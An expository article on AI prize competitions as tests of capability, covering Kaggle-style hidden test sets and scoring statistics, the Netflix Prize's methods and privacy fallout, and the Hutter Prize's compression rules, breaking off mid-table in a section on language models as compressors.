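# Prize competitions as tests of AI capability, from the Netflix Prize and Kaggle to ARC Prize

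## How a prize competition tests AI

In an artificial intelligence (AI) prize competition, a sponsor sets a task, publishes the scoring rules, promises prize money in advance and withholds the data it will use to judge entries. Sponsors have run such contests on predicting film ratings, compressing text, solving olympiad mathematics problems and solving visual puzzles, many of them through Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts contests and scores entries. People often treat the results as evidence about AI in general, taking a high winning score to mean that machines can now do the task and an unclaimed prize to mean that they cannot yet.

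In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) define an AI competition as a task with an objective rule for ranking solutions that independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period. They think such competitions deserve more trust than most other tests of AI, though nearly all of these researchers work for Kaggle and have a stake in that conclusion.

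### The life of an entry

In 2025 a team from the chip maker NVIDIA won the second contest of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, and its entry went through the same stages as most entries. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) write in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* that the organisers had 110 problems that had never appeared online. The organisers published ten as samples, used fifty for the public leaderboard, the ranking everyone can see during a contest, and kept the last fifty for the private test set, which decided the final order.

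Ten samples are too few to train a system on, so the NVIDIA team collected hundreds of thousands of other problems from a web forum. In a more traditional contest, the sponsor supplies the training data. The sponsor takes a set of examples with known answers, gives entrants part of the set with the answers, and withholds the answers to the rest.

The withheld test data must be divided again because entrants learn from their scores. If a team submits fifty versions of its system and keeps whatever raises its public score, the system will partly fit the quirks of the questions used for that score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes Kaggle's remedy, which is to calculate public scores from one portion of the test data and give entrants no feedback on the other until the competition ends.

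Competitions handle hidden test data differently. ARC Prize, a contest in which systems must work out the rule behind small puzzles of coloured squares, uses a semi-private set of 120 tasks for its leaderboard and a private set of 120 for the final scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) warn in *ARC Prize 2025* that the semi-private tasks carry some risk of leakage, since ARC Prize has also run outside companies' models on them. DrivenData, another contest platform, generally uses a third to a half of the test data for the public ranking but computes the final score on all of it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?*. The final score therefore includes questions on which entrants have already had feedback. The organisers of CAFA 5, a contest on predicting what proteins do, ruled out leaked answers by choosing proteins whose function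 no laboratory had yet determined. They scored the 1,625 teams months later against newly published findings.

What a team submits matters as much as the data. In a prediction contest, the sponsor releases every test question without its answer, and the team returns a file of answers. The sponsor never sees the system run. The team can run it for as long as it likes on any hardware, and can look through the test questions by eye. In a code contest, the team submits a program, which the organiser runs on questions the team has never seen. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for Kaggle entrants, explains that Kaggle introduced code contests to stop people from scrutinising the test data.

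Running the code also lets the organiser set a compute budget, which limits an entry's hardware and running time, and cut off internet access. NVIDIA's program had five hours on four graphics processors, offline, and the team could submit once a day. Because the test is secret, entrants learn very little from a bad score. When the NVIDIA team's smaller models did well in its own tests but poorly on the leaderboard, the team could only guess why.

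Before the deadline, each team picks the submissions it wants judged, usually two on Kaggle, according to Packt's handbook. Kaggle then reveals the private leaderboard, but the rankings become official only after its staff check that contestants followed the rules. For its 2026 contest, ARC Prize closed submissions on 2 November and announced results on 4 December. It requires teams to publish their code before they receive an official private score, and its technical staff review the entries before it pays. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $275,000 in progress prizes for the best entries so far, from $75,000 for first place down to $15,000 for eighth. A further $150,000 depended on a score of at least 85%.

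### Contests and ordinary benchmarks

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Usually, anyone can run a system on it at any time, with no spending limit, and report the result.

Sculley and colleagues regard the deadline as a contest's main advantage. Modern language models train on a large share of the internet, so a published question may end up in the next model's training data, a problem known as contamination. As a rule of thumb, they treat a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a company's model over a network. A static benchmark therefore becomes less reliable once it is published. A contest with fresh questions avoids this problem by giving them to every team at about the same time.

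One objection is that an artificial deadline shuts out good work that arrives late. Sculley and colleagues answer that whenever they have pooled the predictions of a Kaggle contest's top submissions in an ensemble, it has beaten the best single entry by little or nothing. They infer that the contestants had extracted nearly all the signal in the data. This is decent evidence about the methods contestants knew at the time, but not about methods nobody had yet tried, which can matter a great deal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning private score in ARC Prize's main puzzle contest was 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

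The resource rules make entries more comparable than benchmark scores often are, because a benchmark score may depend heavily on how much someone spent to get it. The rules also limit what a result shows, since an entry that fails within five hours on four processors might succeed within fifty hours.

A prize competition ranks only the teams that choose to enter, whereas the maker of a benchmark can test every well-known system. Prize money attracts some teams, but the conditions attached to it put off others. ARC Prize, for example, pays only for code released under a permissive public licence, and a company that sells access to its model has an obvious reason to refuse that condition. An unclaimed prize may therefore mean that the task is too hard for current AI, or that the people who could have done it did not enter.

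### Chance in a score

NVIDIA's entry solved 34 of the 50 private problems, or 68%. It would probably have scored a little differently on another 50 problems of the same kind, and the standard error gives the typical size of that difference. Each problem is scored 1 or 0, so if the system's long-run success rate is p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent problems divides the variance by n, so the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.68 and n = 50, this is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50) = 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side runs from about 55% to 81%. With 500 problems, the standard error would have been 2.1 points.

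Part of this chance comes from the choice of problems and part from the system itself. Moshkov and colleagues set their model to pick the most probable next word at every step, which should give identical answers to identical questions. Its answers still varied, perhaps because small rounding errors built up over a long solution. Their public score also varied substantially between submissions, and they found it hard to tell which changes were improvements.

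The standard error of 6.6 points overstates the uncertainty in comparing two teams, though, because both teams faced the same problems. Suppose a rival solved 31 of the 50, or 62%, which is 6 points behind NVIDIA. If the two teams had faced separate sets of problems, the standard error of that gap would be 9.5 points. But suppose both teams solved the same 30 problems and both failed on another 15. The gap then comes entirely from the other five, of which NVIDIA solved four and the rival one, and its standard error falls to 4.4 points. The result is still not decisive, because five tosses of a fair coin give four or more heads about 19% of the time. This calculation requires the results for each problem, not just the two totals.

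### The best of many scores

A winning score also overstates the team's ability on average, which no single team's standard error captures. Each score reflects both ability and luck, and among teams of similar ability, the luckiest tends to score highest. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

The size of the effect depends on the number of close competitors and on how much of their luck is shared. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tabulates the expected maximum of several normally distributed errors. The middle column below uses those values for teams that all have a true ability of 68%. The right-hand column is for teams that attempt the same fifty problems and whose results have a correlation of 0.79, as in the two-team example above. Shared luck raises or lowers every score together,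 so only the unshared part affects who wins. This multiplies the effect by √(1 − 0.79), or about 0.46.

| Teams of equal ability | Expected overstatement, separate problems (points) | Expected overstatement, same problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 14.8 | 6.8 |

Real teams differ in ability, and when one is far better than the rest, it wins on merit and the overstatement mostly disappears. The table is closer to the worst case, where many teams of similar ability compete at the top.

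Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the effect, using eight configurations of one small language model and 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. When each configuration answered eight different questions, the best score exceeded the true ability of the best configuration by 18.9 points on average. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the excess was 3.1 points. Much of the difference comes from the shorter test, since cutting 64 questions to eight multiplies the error by about 2.8. Giving each configuration different questions accounts for roughly another factor of two.

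The winner's score is less inflated on a large public leaderboard, but the excess still matters. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks with results for 173 models. They drew 5,000 random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than that. Each of the two leaders kept first place in only about 30% of the samples. The method treats the tasks as independent draws from one pool, which real tasks may not be. But when the researchers ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other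 half, the method reduced the average error in the top score across their benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret does not reduce this bias, which comes from sampling rather than leaks. A private test set protects a contest against teams that tune their systems to the questions, but luck can still inflate the winner's score. Using more problems reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many.

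Contest rules can add a second round of selection within each team. On Kaggle, a team must choose its final submissions before it sees any private score. As a reply in the thread *Which submission is picked for the leaderboard* explains, DrivenData bases the final ranking on each team's best private score across all its submissions. A team with many submissions therefore has many chances to get lucky. A sponsor could get an unbiased score by running the winning entry again on new problems.

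### Whose ability, under which limits

Even if luck played no part in a score, it would still be unclear what the score measures. NVIDIA's team started with Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model from another Chinese company. Both are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines. Entrants in offline contests who want to use a language model generally have to start with an open-weight model or train their own. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are mostly closed and available only over the internet, which the contest machines can't access.

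The organisers sometimes test frontier models themselves, outside the contest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model scored 62.7% on a set of semi-private interactive puzzles in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. Scores from inside and outside the contest can differ widely in the same year, as they come from different systems on different budgets. In 2025 the best contest entry on ARC Prize's static puzzles reached 24% at about 20 cents a task. Chollet and colleagues also verified a score of 54%, at $31 a task, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a harness, which is software that gives the model the task and manages its attempts.

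The limits also affect which system a team enters. By the end of the contest, NVIDIA's team had a model that did much better in its own tests, but the team never got a high leaderboard score with it. One possible reason, according to Moshkov and colleagues, is that the newer model wrote answers about 10% longer, while the program depended on finishing easy problems quickly to save time for hard ones. Interpreting a winning score therefore requires knowing whose work produced it and under which limits. The 68% was achieved by a particular program on particular hardware, and part of the credit belongs to companies that never entered.

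## The Netflix Prize and the value of a better score

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. A team won the prize almost three years later, but Netflix left most of the winning system out of its product.

*The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) explains why Netflix wanted outside help. Its researchers had read about many other ways to predict ratings, but academics had tested them on a few million ratings at most, and Netflix had about a billion. Its small team would have needed a long time to test them all at that scale, so the chief executive, Reed Hastings, suggested a contest.

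### The data, the prizes and the score

Under its published rules (Netflix, 2006), Netflix gave entrants more than 100 million ratings of nearly 18,000 films, on a scale of one to five stars, made by about 480,000 customers from 1998 to 2005. It withheld another 2.8 million recent ratings, and teams submitted predictions of these rather than programs. Netflix secretly split the withheld ratings at random into two halves. Scores on the "quiz" half appeared on the public leaderboard, and the "test" half served as the private test set.

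Each year the best team could also win a $50,000 progress prize if it cut the previous winner's error by at least 1%. Winners of either prize had to license their method to Netflix and let the company publish a description of it, but not the code.

Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE). If r is a customer's actual rating, r̂ is the prediction and n is the number of ratings, then

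RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (r̂ − r)² )

Suppose four ratings are 4, 3, 5 and 2 stars, and a system predicts 3.5, 3, 4 and 3. The errors are −0.5, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares are 0.25, 0, 1 and 1. The average of the squares is 0.5625, and its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is 0.75 stars. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Four misses of half a star add up to two stars, as does one miss of two stars with three perfect predictions, but the RMSE is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

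Using each film's average rating as the prediction gives an error of 1.0540 on the quiz half, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Cinematch scored 0.9514 and the target was 0.8563, so the prize required an improvement over Cinematch nearly as large as Cinematch's improvement over the film averages. On the test half, Cinematch scored 0.9525 and the target was 0.8572.

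### A tie after three years

Progress was fast at first. BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T Labs, won the 2007 progress prize with an improvement of 8.43%. On the second-to-last day, two rivals merged and tied its score. They would have won the tie because their entry had arrived 72 seconds earlier, but BellKor used its last submission to finish ahead, by 8.43% to 8.38%.

The second year added only about one percentage point. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reports that BellKor teamed up with BigChaos, a team of two Austrian researchers, and won the 2008 prize with a 9.46% improvement. The two teams then merged with a third, Pragmatic Theory, to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. On 26 June 2009 the merged team announced a quiz score of 0.8558, in a message reproduced in MetaFilter's *Cinematch++* (2009). The score was 10.05%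 better than Cinematch's, and under the rules every other team then had 30 days to respond.

Many of the rival teams merged to form The Ensemble. According to Slashdot's *Netflix Prize Contest Ends, Down To the Wire*, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos retook the lead with 20 minutes left on the last day, and The Ensemble passed it again with four minutes left, by 0.01 of a percentage point. But on the hidden half of the test data, both teams scored 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. The rules rounded scores to four decimal places and gave ties to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars.

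### Matrix factorisation

The most successful single method in the contest was matrix factorisation. Imagine the ratings as a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. The Netflix table has about 8.5 billion cells, of which only 1.2% contain a rating, and the task is to fill in some of the others. Matrix factorisation gives each film i a short list of numbers, qᵢ, and each customer u a list of the same length, pᵤ. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

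r̂ᵤᵢ = qᵢ · pᵤ = qᵢ₁pᵤ₁ + qᵢ₂pᵤ₂ + … + qᵢ_f pᵤ_f

Each position in the list works as a scale. A film's number might place it between serious and escapist, and a customer's number would measure how much they like escapist films. The scales emerge from the ratings, and nobody chooses them. Koren and colleagues plotted the two most important scales in the Netflix data. The first ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the second from mainstream films to quirky independent ones.

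Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with individual taste, because some films are widely liked and some customers are harsh. The model therefore starts from the overall average μ and adds a correction bᵢ for the film and bᵤ for the customer:

r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and a customer called Joe tends to give 0.3 less. The model's starting prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars, before it adjusts for his taste.

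To find the numbers, the system minimises the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty keeps the numbers small unless the data strongly support larger ones, which matters most for customers who have rated only a few films. The system goes through the ratings one at a time. For each it calculates the error e = r − r̂ and then adjusts both lists slightly, by a step size γ:

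qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(e pᵤ − λqᵢ)

pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(e qᵢ − λpᵤ)

Suppose *Titanic* has the list (1.0, 0.5) and Joe has (0.4, −0.2). Their product is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which the model adds to the 3.9 it gets from the averages to predict 4.2 stars. If Joe gave 5, the error is 0.8. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, the film's list becomes (1.030, 0.483) and Joe's becomes (0.479, −0.160). The new prediction, with the averages held fixed, is about 4.32. The system repeats this step for each of the 100 million ratings, usually going through the full set dozens of times.

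A contestant using the name Simon Funk popularised this procedure in a blog post in December 2006, two months into the contest, and other teams built on it. Some later gains came from noticing patterns in how customers rated films. The films a person chose to rate were informative even without the scores, since someone who has rated many fantasy films will probably like *The Lord of the Rings*. Tastes and rating habits also changed over time, and people's standards could shift from one day to the next.

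### What blending added

No single model reached a 10% improvement. The winners combined the predictions of many models, which helps when the models make different mistakes. If two models have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their predictions multiplies the RMSE by √((1 + ρ)/2). A correlation of 0.93 gives a reduction of just under 2%.

The teams learned to build each model to improve the blend rather than to be accurate on its own. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes training models one after another and stopping each when it most improved the combination of models so far. This made the combination more accurate, although many of the models became less accurate on their own. The team then used neural networks and decision trees to combine different subsets of the predictions, and fed the results into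 a final weighted sum of about 820 sets of predictions.

Choosing the weights by ordinary regression requires the true ratings, which Netflix kept secret. The team worked around this by using the leaderboard. If x stands for one model's predictions and y for the true ratings, then

Σxy = ½ [ Σx² + Σy² − Σ(x − y)² ]

The regression requires the quantity on the left side. The team could calculate the first term on the right from its own predictions and estimate the second from the known variance of the quiz ratings. The third followed from the model's public score. Each submission thus revealed something about the hidden answers, which is partly why Netflix limited teams to one a day.

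Fitting weights in this way makes the quiz score too optimistic. Töscher and colleagues calculated that with 800 sets of predictions, the quiz error would be about 0.0007 lower than the test error, before any difference in difficulty between the halves. They penalized large weights, which removed an estimated 0.0003 of this gap. The remaining 0.0004 equals about 0.04 percentage points of improvement, and is this small because each half contained about 1.4 million ratings. Even so, a quiz improvement of 10.09% was not enough for the team to be sure it had passed 10% on the test half.

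The table compares single models with blends on the quiz half. The 2007 scores come from *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account by a Netflix researcher, and from the winning team. The score for the best factorisation model of 2009 comes from *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009).

| System | Quiz RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | −10.8% |
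| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0% |
| Matrix factorisation, 2007 | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| The same, blended with one other method | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| 2007 progress prize, 107 sets of predictions | 0.8712 | 8.4% |
| Best single factorisation model, 2009 | 0.8762 | 7.9% |
| Grand prize, about 820 sets of predictions | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

In 2007, a blend of two methods achieved 89% of that year's winning gain. In 2009, one model provided 78% of the winners' total improvement, and blending provided the other 22%. It is less clear how few models would have been enough for the grand prize. Töscher and colleagues passed the required 10% improvement with only 18 sets of predictions, but 11 of those were blends of other models.

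The last stretch of the contest was mostly about blending. Koren writes that in the final 30 days, the team judged that even a novel and accurate model was unlikely to make a difference, and that better blending was a less risky way to improve the score slightly. This was a sensible way to win the million-dollar prize, but it made the system much more complicated to run.

### What Netflix put into service

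Netflix used the two main methods from the contest's first year, matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that learns hidden patterns in each customer's ratings. Its engineers had to rework both because contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than five billion, and because the programs could not adapt as customers added new ratings. Amatriain reports that both methods were still part of the recommendation system in 2013.

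Netflix also evaluated some of the new methods in the final ensemble, but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Going from the two-method blend to the grand prize score would have reduced the RMSE by about 0.025 stars.

By then Netflix's business had changed as well. When it posted discs, customers chose films days before watching them, and a star rating was the main sign that someone had watched a film. With streaming, Netflix could see what people played, searched for and browsed, and it had to help them choose something to watch immediately. Its main problem became ranking titles. Amatriain gives a simple ranking formula in which a title's score is a weighted sum of its overall popularity and the customer's predicted rating. Netflix learned the weights from past behaviour and added many other inputs, so the predicted rating, which contestants had spent three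 years improving, was now one of many.

A lower RMSE does not guarantee better recommendations, even when ratings are the only data available. Suppose a customer would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars. One system predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 1, for an RMSE of 0.45, and recommends the second-best film. Another predicts 5, 4 and 2.5, which ranks the films correctly despite an RMSE of 0.87.

One of Koren's models ignored individual taste and used only general effects, such as how generously a customer rated on a given day, how well people liked a film, and how many films the customer rated that day. It still scored 0.9278, about 2.5% better than Cinematch. Koren points out that such a model cannot produce personalised recommendations, however accurate it is. He suspects that the number of films rated in a day helps because people who rate many films at once tend to pick the ones they remember loving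 or hating. If so, part of the gain came from predicting which films people choose to rate, which is of little use to someone deciding what to watch.

An average over millions of ratings can also hide persistent errors on individual films. After the contest, the blog post *Netflix Prize* (2009) calculated the winning system's error for each film. *Napoleon Dynamite*, an offbeat comedy that contestants had found hard to predict, still had the highest RMSE, 1.1934, of any film with more than 50,000 ratings.

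Some of the remaining error was probably impossible for any method to remove, because people do not rate consistently. Amatriain thinks this inconsistency limited accuracy to a level fairly close to the prize threshold, which may explain why the last fraction of a point took so long. If Netflix had demanded a somewhat larger improvement, the prize might have gone unclaimed because of noise in the ratings, and people could easily have blamed the algorithms instead.

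### Whether the contest paid for itself

Netflix got reasonable value from the contest even though it did not use the ensemble. It paid $1.1 million in prizes, including two progress prizes, and got two methods that it used for years. The 2007 winners reported more than 2,000 hours of work on their entry, so their $50,000 prize came to less than $25 an hour, and Netflix paid the losing teams nothing. Amatriain says a better recommendation algorithm can be worth millions of dollars to a business.

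Netflix also gained publicity from the contest. More than 48,000 teams from 182 countries had downloaded the data by the summer of 2009, and Koren credits the contest with wide press coverage and a clear rise in research on recommendation. Bell and colleagues add that it drew many talented people into the field, which gave companies such as Netflix more specialists to hire. These judgements come from people who won the prize or worked for the sponsor, and none of them estimates the value of the publicity or the recruits. The evidence that the methods were valuable is stronger, because Netflix used them.

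The methods Netflix used came from the first year of the competition, so it would have done nearly as well if everyone had stopped at an 8.43% improvement. The million-dollar prize may have been necessary to attract so many teams, but meeting the 10% target added little to the product.

### The subscribers in the data

The competition also put customers' privacy at risk. Bell and colleagues praised the data set because it came from paying customers in a realistic setting, but that also made it sensitive. Netflix had removed names, replaced customer numbers with random ones, and altered some of the ratings and dates.

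These precautions failed. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew only a little about a subscriber's viewing could easily find that person's record, even if some of what they knew was wrong. By comparing the Netflix data with the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films publicly, they identified the records of known users. Those records could expose ratings the users had never made public, from which the researchers inferred apparent political preferences.

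The attack works because combinations of films are distinctive. Suppose 1% of subscribers have rated each of three obscure films. If people chose films independently, only one subscriber in a million would have rated all three, and the data set contained fewer than half a million people. Real tastes overlap, so an attacker may need more films. But the average customer in the data had rated about 200, and the dates of the ratings narrow the search further.

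Narayanan and Shmatikov published their paper in February 2008, while the contest was running. Netflix nevertheless made the complete data set available for download after the contest ended, together with the winning predictions. It also announced a second contest, which would have given entrants more information about subscribers, including their ages, sexes and postcodes. Subscribers sued over the first release, and the US Federal Trade Commission raised concerns about privacy. Netflix cancelled the second contest in March 2010.

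## The Hutter Prize and compression as a measure of intelligence

The Hutter Prize has no hidden data, unlike the Netflix Prize, which kept its test ratings secret. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter started it in the summer of 2006, shortly before Netflix announced its contest, and intended it as a measure of intelligence. He offered a fund of €50,000, which he has since raised to €500,000, for compressing a public file of Wikipedia text into less space than anyone had managed before. The compression must be lossless, meaning that a program can restore the file exactly.

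He sets out his reasoning in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers. Informally, he takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Acting well requires predicting what will happen, and he holds that better compression leads to better prediction. For example, a thousand digits of π look random to someone who doesn't recognise them, and that person can't shorten the sequence or predict the next digit. Recognising the digits makes both possible, because a short program generates π.

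Hutter argues that predicting text takes understanding. As an example, he blanks out words in an encyclopedia passage about the markup languages HTML and XML. A program that only matches patterns could fill the blanks before "documents" with those two names, because they occur together earlier. Another blank comes before "types" and a list of two items, so a reader has to count the items to fill it with "two". Other blanks require knowledge of markup languages. A program that can predict more of these words has to store less.

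*Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, by Hutter's collaborator Matt Mahoney, makes the stronger claim that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. A program that assigned the right probability to every possible text would also assign the right probability to every reply to a question, and could use those probabilities to answer. The argument is plausible for an ideal compressor, but it doesn't show that a small improvement in compression makes a program proportionally better at conversation.

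### From predictions to bits

Arithmetic coding turns predictions into a compressed file. If a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that actually comes next, the coder spends −log₂ p bits on it. A whole text therefore takes

L = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

bits, where xₜ is the symbol at position t. A symbol with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a symbol with probability 1/8 costs three.

Two hypothetical predictors guess the letters of the string "banana". The first treats all 26 letters as equally likely. The second starts with a low probability for b and a high one for a, then learns the repeating pattern.

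| Letter | First predictor | Bits | Second predictor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1/26 | 4.7 | 1/64 | 6 |
| a | 1/26 | 4.7 | 1/4 | 2 |
| n | 1/26 | 4.7 | 1/4 | 2 |
| a | 1/26 | 4.7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| n | 1/26 | 4.7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a | 1/26 | 4.7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 28.2 | | 13 |

The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one slice per letter, each as wide as that letter's probability. With the second predictor, it keeps the slice for b, which is 1/64 wide. It then divides that slice in the same way and keeps the part for a, which is 1/256 wide. After six letters the remaining slice is 1/8192, or 2⁻¹³, wide, and the compressed file is a binary number inside it. *Information Capacity* (2025) gives the file's length as the total number of bits, rounded up, plus one, which is 14 bits here. The extra bit is negligible on a long file.

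To decompress, a program with the same predictor checks which slice contains the number, writes b, and repeats the process for the next letter. It needs the predictor but not the text. Developers train language models to minimise the average of the same quantity, −log₂ p. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) points out that they are therefore training the models to compress.

### What counts toward the size

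The first contest file, enwik8, was 100 MB of English Wikipedia, small enough for the home computers of 2006 to handle. In 2020 Hutter increased the file size, the prize fund and the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold. The new file, enwik9, is exactly one billion bytes. About three quarters of it is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and other markup.

The Hutter Prize rules define the total size S as the combined size of the compressor and the archive it produces. The archive must unpack itself without outside files, so it contains the decompressor. If the decompressor's size did not count, a contestant could hide all of enwik9 inside it and submit an empty archive. Hutter also counts the compressor because a contestant could otherwise prepare the archive on a much larger machine and submit a "compressor" that merely writes it out.

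An entry that reduces the record from L to S earns

€500,000 × (L − S)/L

provided the reduction is at least 1%. In September 2024, for example, an entry cut the record from 112,578,322 bytes to 110,793,128, or by 1.59%, and earned €7,950. The fund does not shrink after an award, and the contest has no final threshold, so there is no grand prize to go unclaimed.

Entries can use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, but no graphics processors. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. On a single core of the prize's test laptop, that is about 49 hours. Hutter wants to reward ideas over spending, and he recalls that the first winner had to cycle eight kilometres to a friend's computer to test his code.

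### The records and the programs behind them

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists eight awards, which add up to €37,895.

| Date | Winner | File | Total size (bytes) | Bits per character | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 17,073,018 | 1.37 | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 16,481,655 | 1.32 | €1,732 |
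| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 15,949,688 | 1.28 | €1,614 |
| November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 15,284,944 | 1.22 | €2,085 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | enwik9 | 115,352,938 | 0.92 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | enwik9 | 114,156,155 | 0.91 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | enwik9 | 112,578,322 | 0.90 | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | enwik9 | 110,793,128 | 0.89 | €7,950 |

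The drop in bits per character between 2017 and 2021 comes mostly from the larger file, which gives a program more text to learn from.

As of April 2026, the latest record listed was still the one from 2024. In August, Bowery (2026), a member of the prize committee, reported in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* that the rate of submissions had increased 30-fold, and offered a tool to help the committee check them. One 2026 entry, *cmix-obias*, modifies another, *cmix-lex*, which builds on the 2024 winner.

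Luck matters far less in the Hutter Prize than in a contest with 50 problems. Suppose two programs compress equally well in the long run, but typically differ by half a bit on any one character. Over a billion independent characters, the standard error of the total difference is 0.5 × √10⁹, or about 16,000 bits (2 KB). Neighbouring characters are not independent, but even an error ten times larger would be far smaller than the 1.1 MB improvement needed for an award.

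The winning programs descend from PAQ, a family of compressors that blend many simple predictors, much as the Netflix teams did. Each predictor estimates the probability pᵢ that the next bit is a 1, using a different context, such as the last few letters or the current column of a table. A mixer converts each estimate to sᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), multiplies it by a weight wᵢ, and turns the sum back into a probability:

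p = 1/(1 + e^(−Σ wᵢsᵢ))

If two predictors give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and both weights are 1, their log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41 add up to about 1.79, and the mixer's estimate p is 0.86, closer to certainty than either prediction. Once the bit y is known, the mixer changes each weight in proportion to (y − p)sᵢ, where sᵢ is that predictor's log-odds. This raises the weights of the predictors that favoured the correct bit. The decompressor repeats these updates as it restores the file, so the archive doesn't have to contain the learned weights.

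Recent winners also tailored their programs to Wikipedia. *fx-cmix*, which won in February 2024, added contexts for links, tables, quotations and brackets. Its successor, *fx2-cmix*, reordered the articles. Putting similar articles together helps because the program has just seen much of the vocabulary. The rules allow this tailoring, but Fraser (2026) asks in *The Hutter Prize* whether entries are learning meaning or formatting, and whether they overfit this one file. Hutter expects the major progress to come from programs that learn rules from the data. But small gains were enough to win, and from July 2019 to September 2024 the record fell by only 5% while language models improved greatly.

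The record also poses a problem for the claim that good compression requires understanding. Hutter cites estimates by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English text contains about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. The 2024 winner reached 0.89 bits, well inside that range, but it can't hold a conversation. The comparison is rough because a quarter of the file is markup, which tends to be more regular than prose. A compression score also gives every bit equal weight. Raising the probability of "two" in Hutter's passage from 10% to 90% saves 3.2 bits, and a program can save as much by predicting a few brackets. Understanding may become necessary only after a program has exhausted the easier patterns, and nobody knows how small the file would be by then.

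### Language models as compressors

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) used existing language models as the predictors for arithmetic coding. It tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on a gigabyte each of text, images and speech. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, against 32.3% for gzip. Although that model was trained mostly on text, it also compressed image patches to 43.4%, against 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

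These figures exclude the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, 140 times the size of the file. The table below compares it with other programs on enwik9. The gzip and xz totals come from Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a ranking with no prize money or hardware limits. The compressor *ts_zip* uses a language model with 169 million parameters, and the right-hand column assumes one byte per parameter.

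| Program | Model not counted (MB) | Model counted (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 323 | 323 |
| xz | 197 | 197 |
| ts_zip | 135 | 304 |
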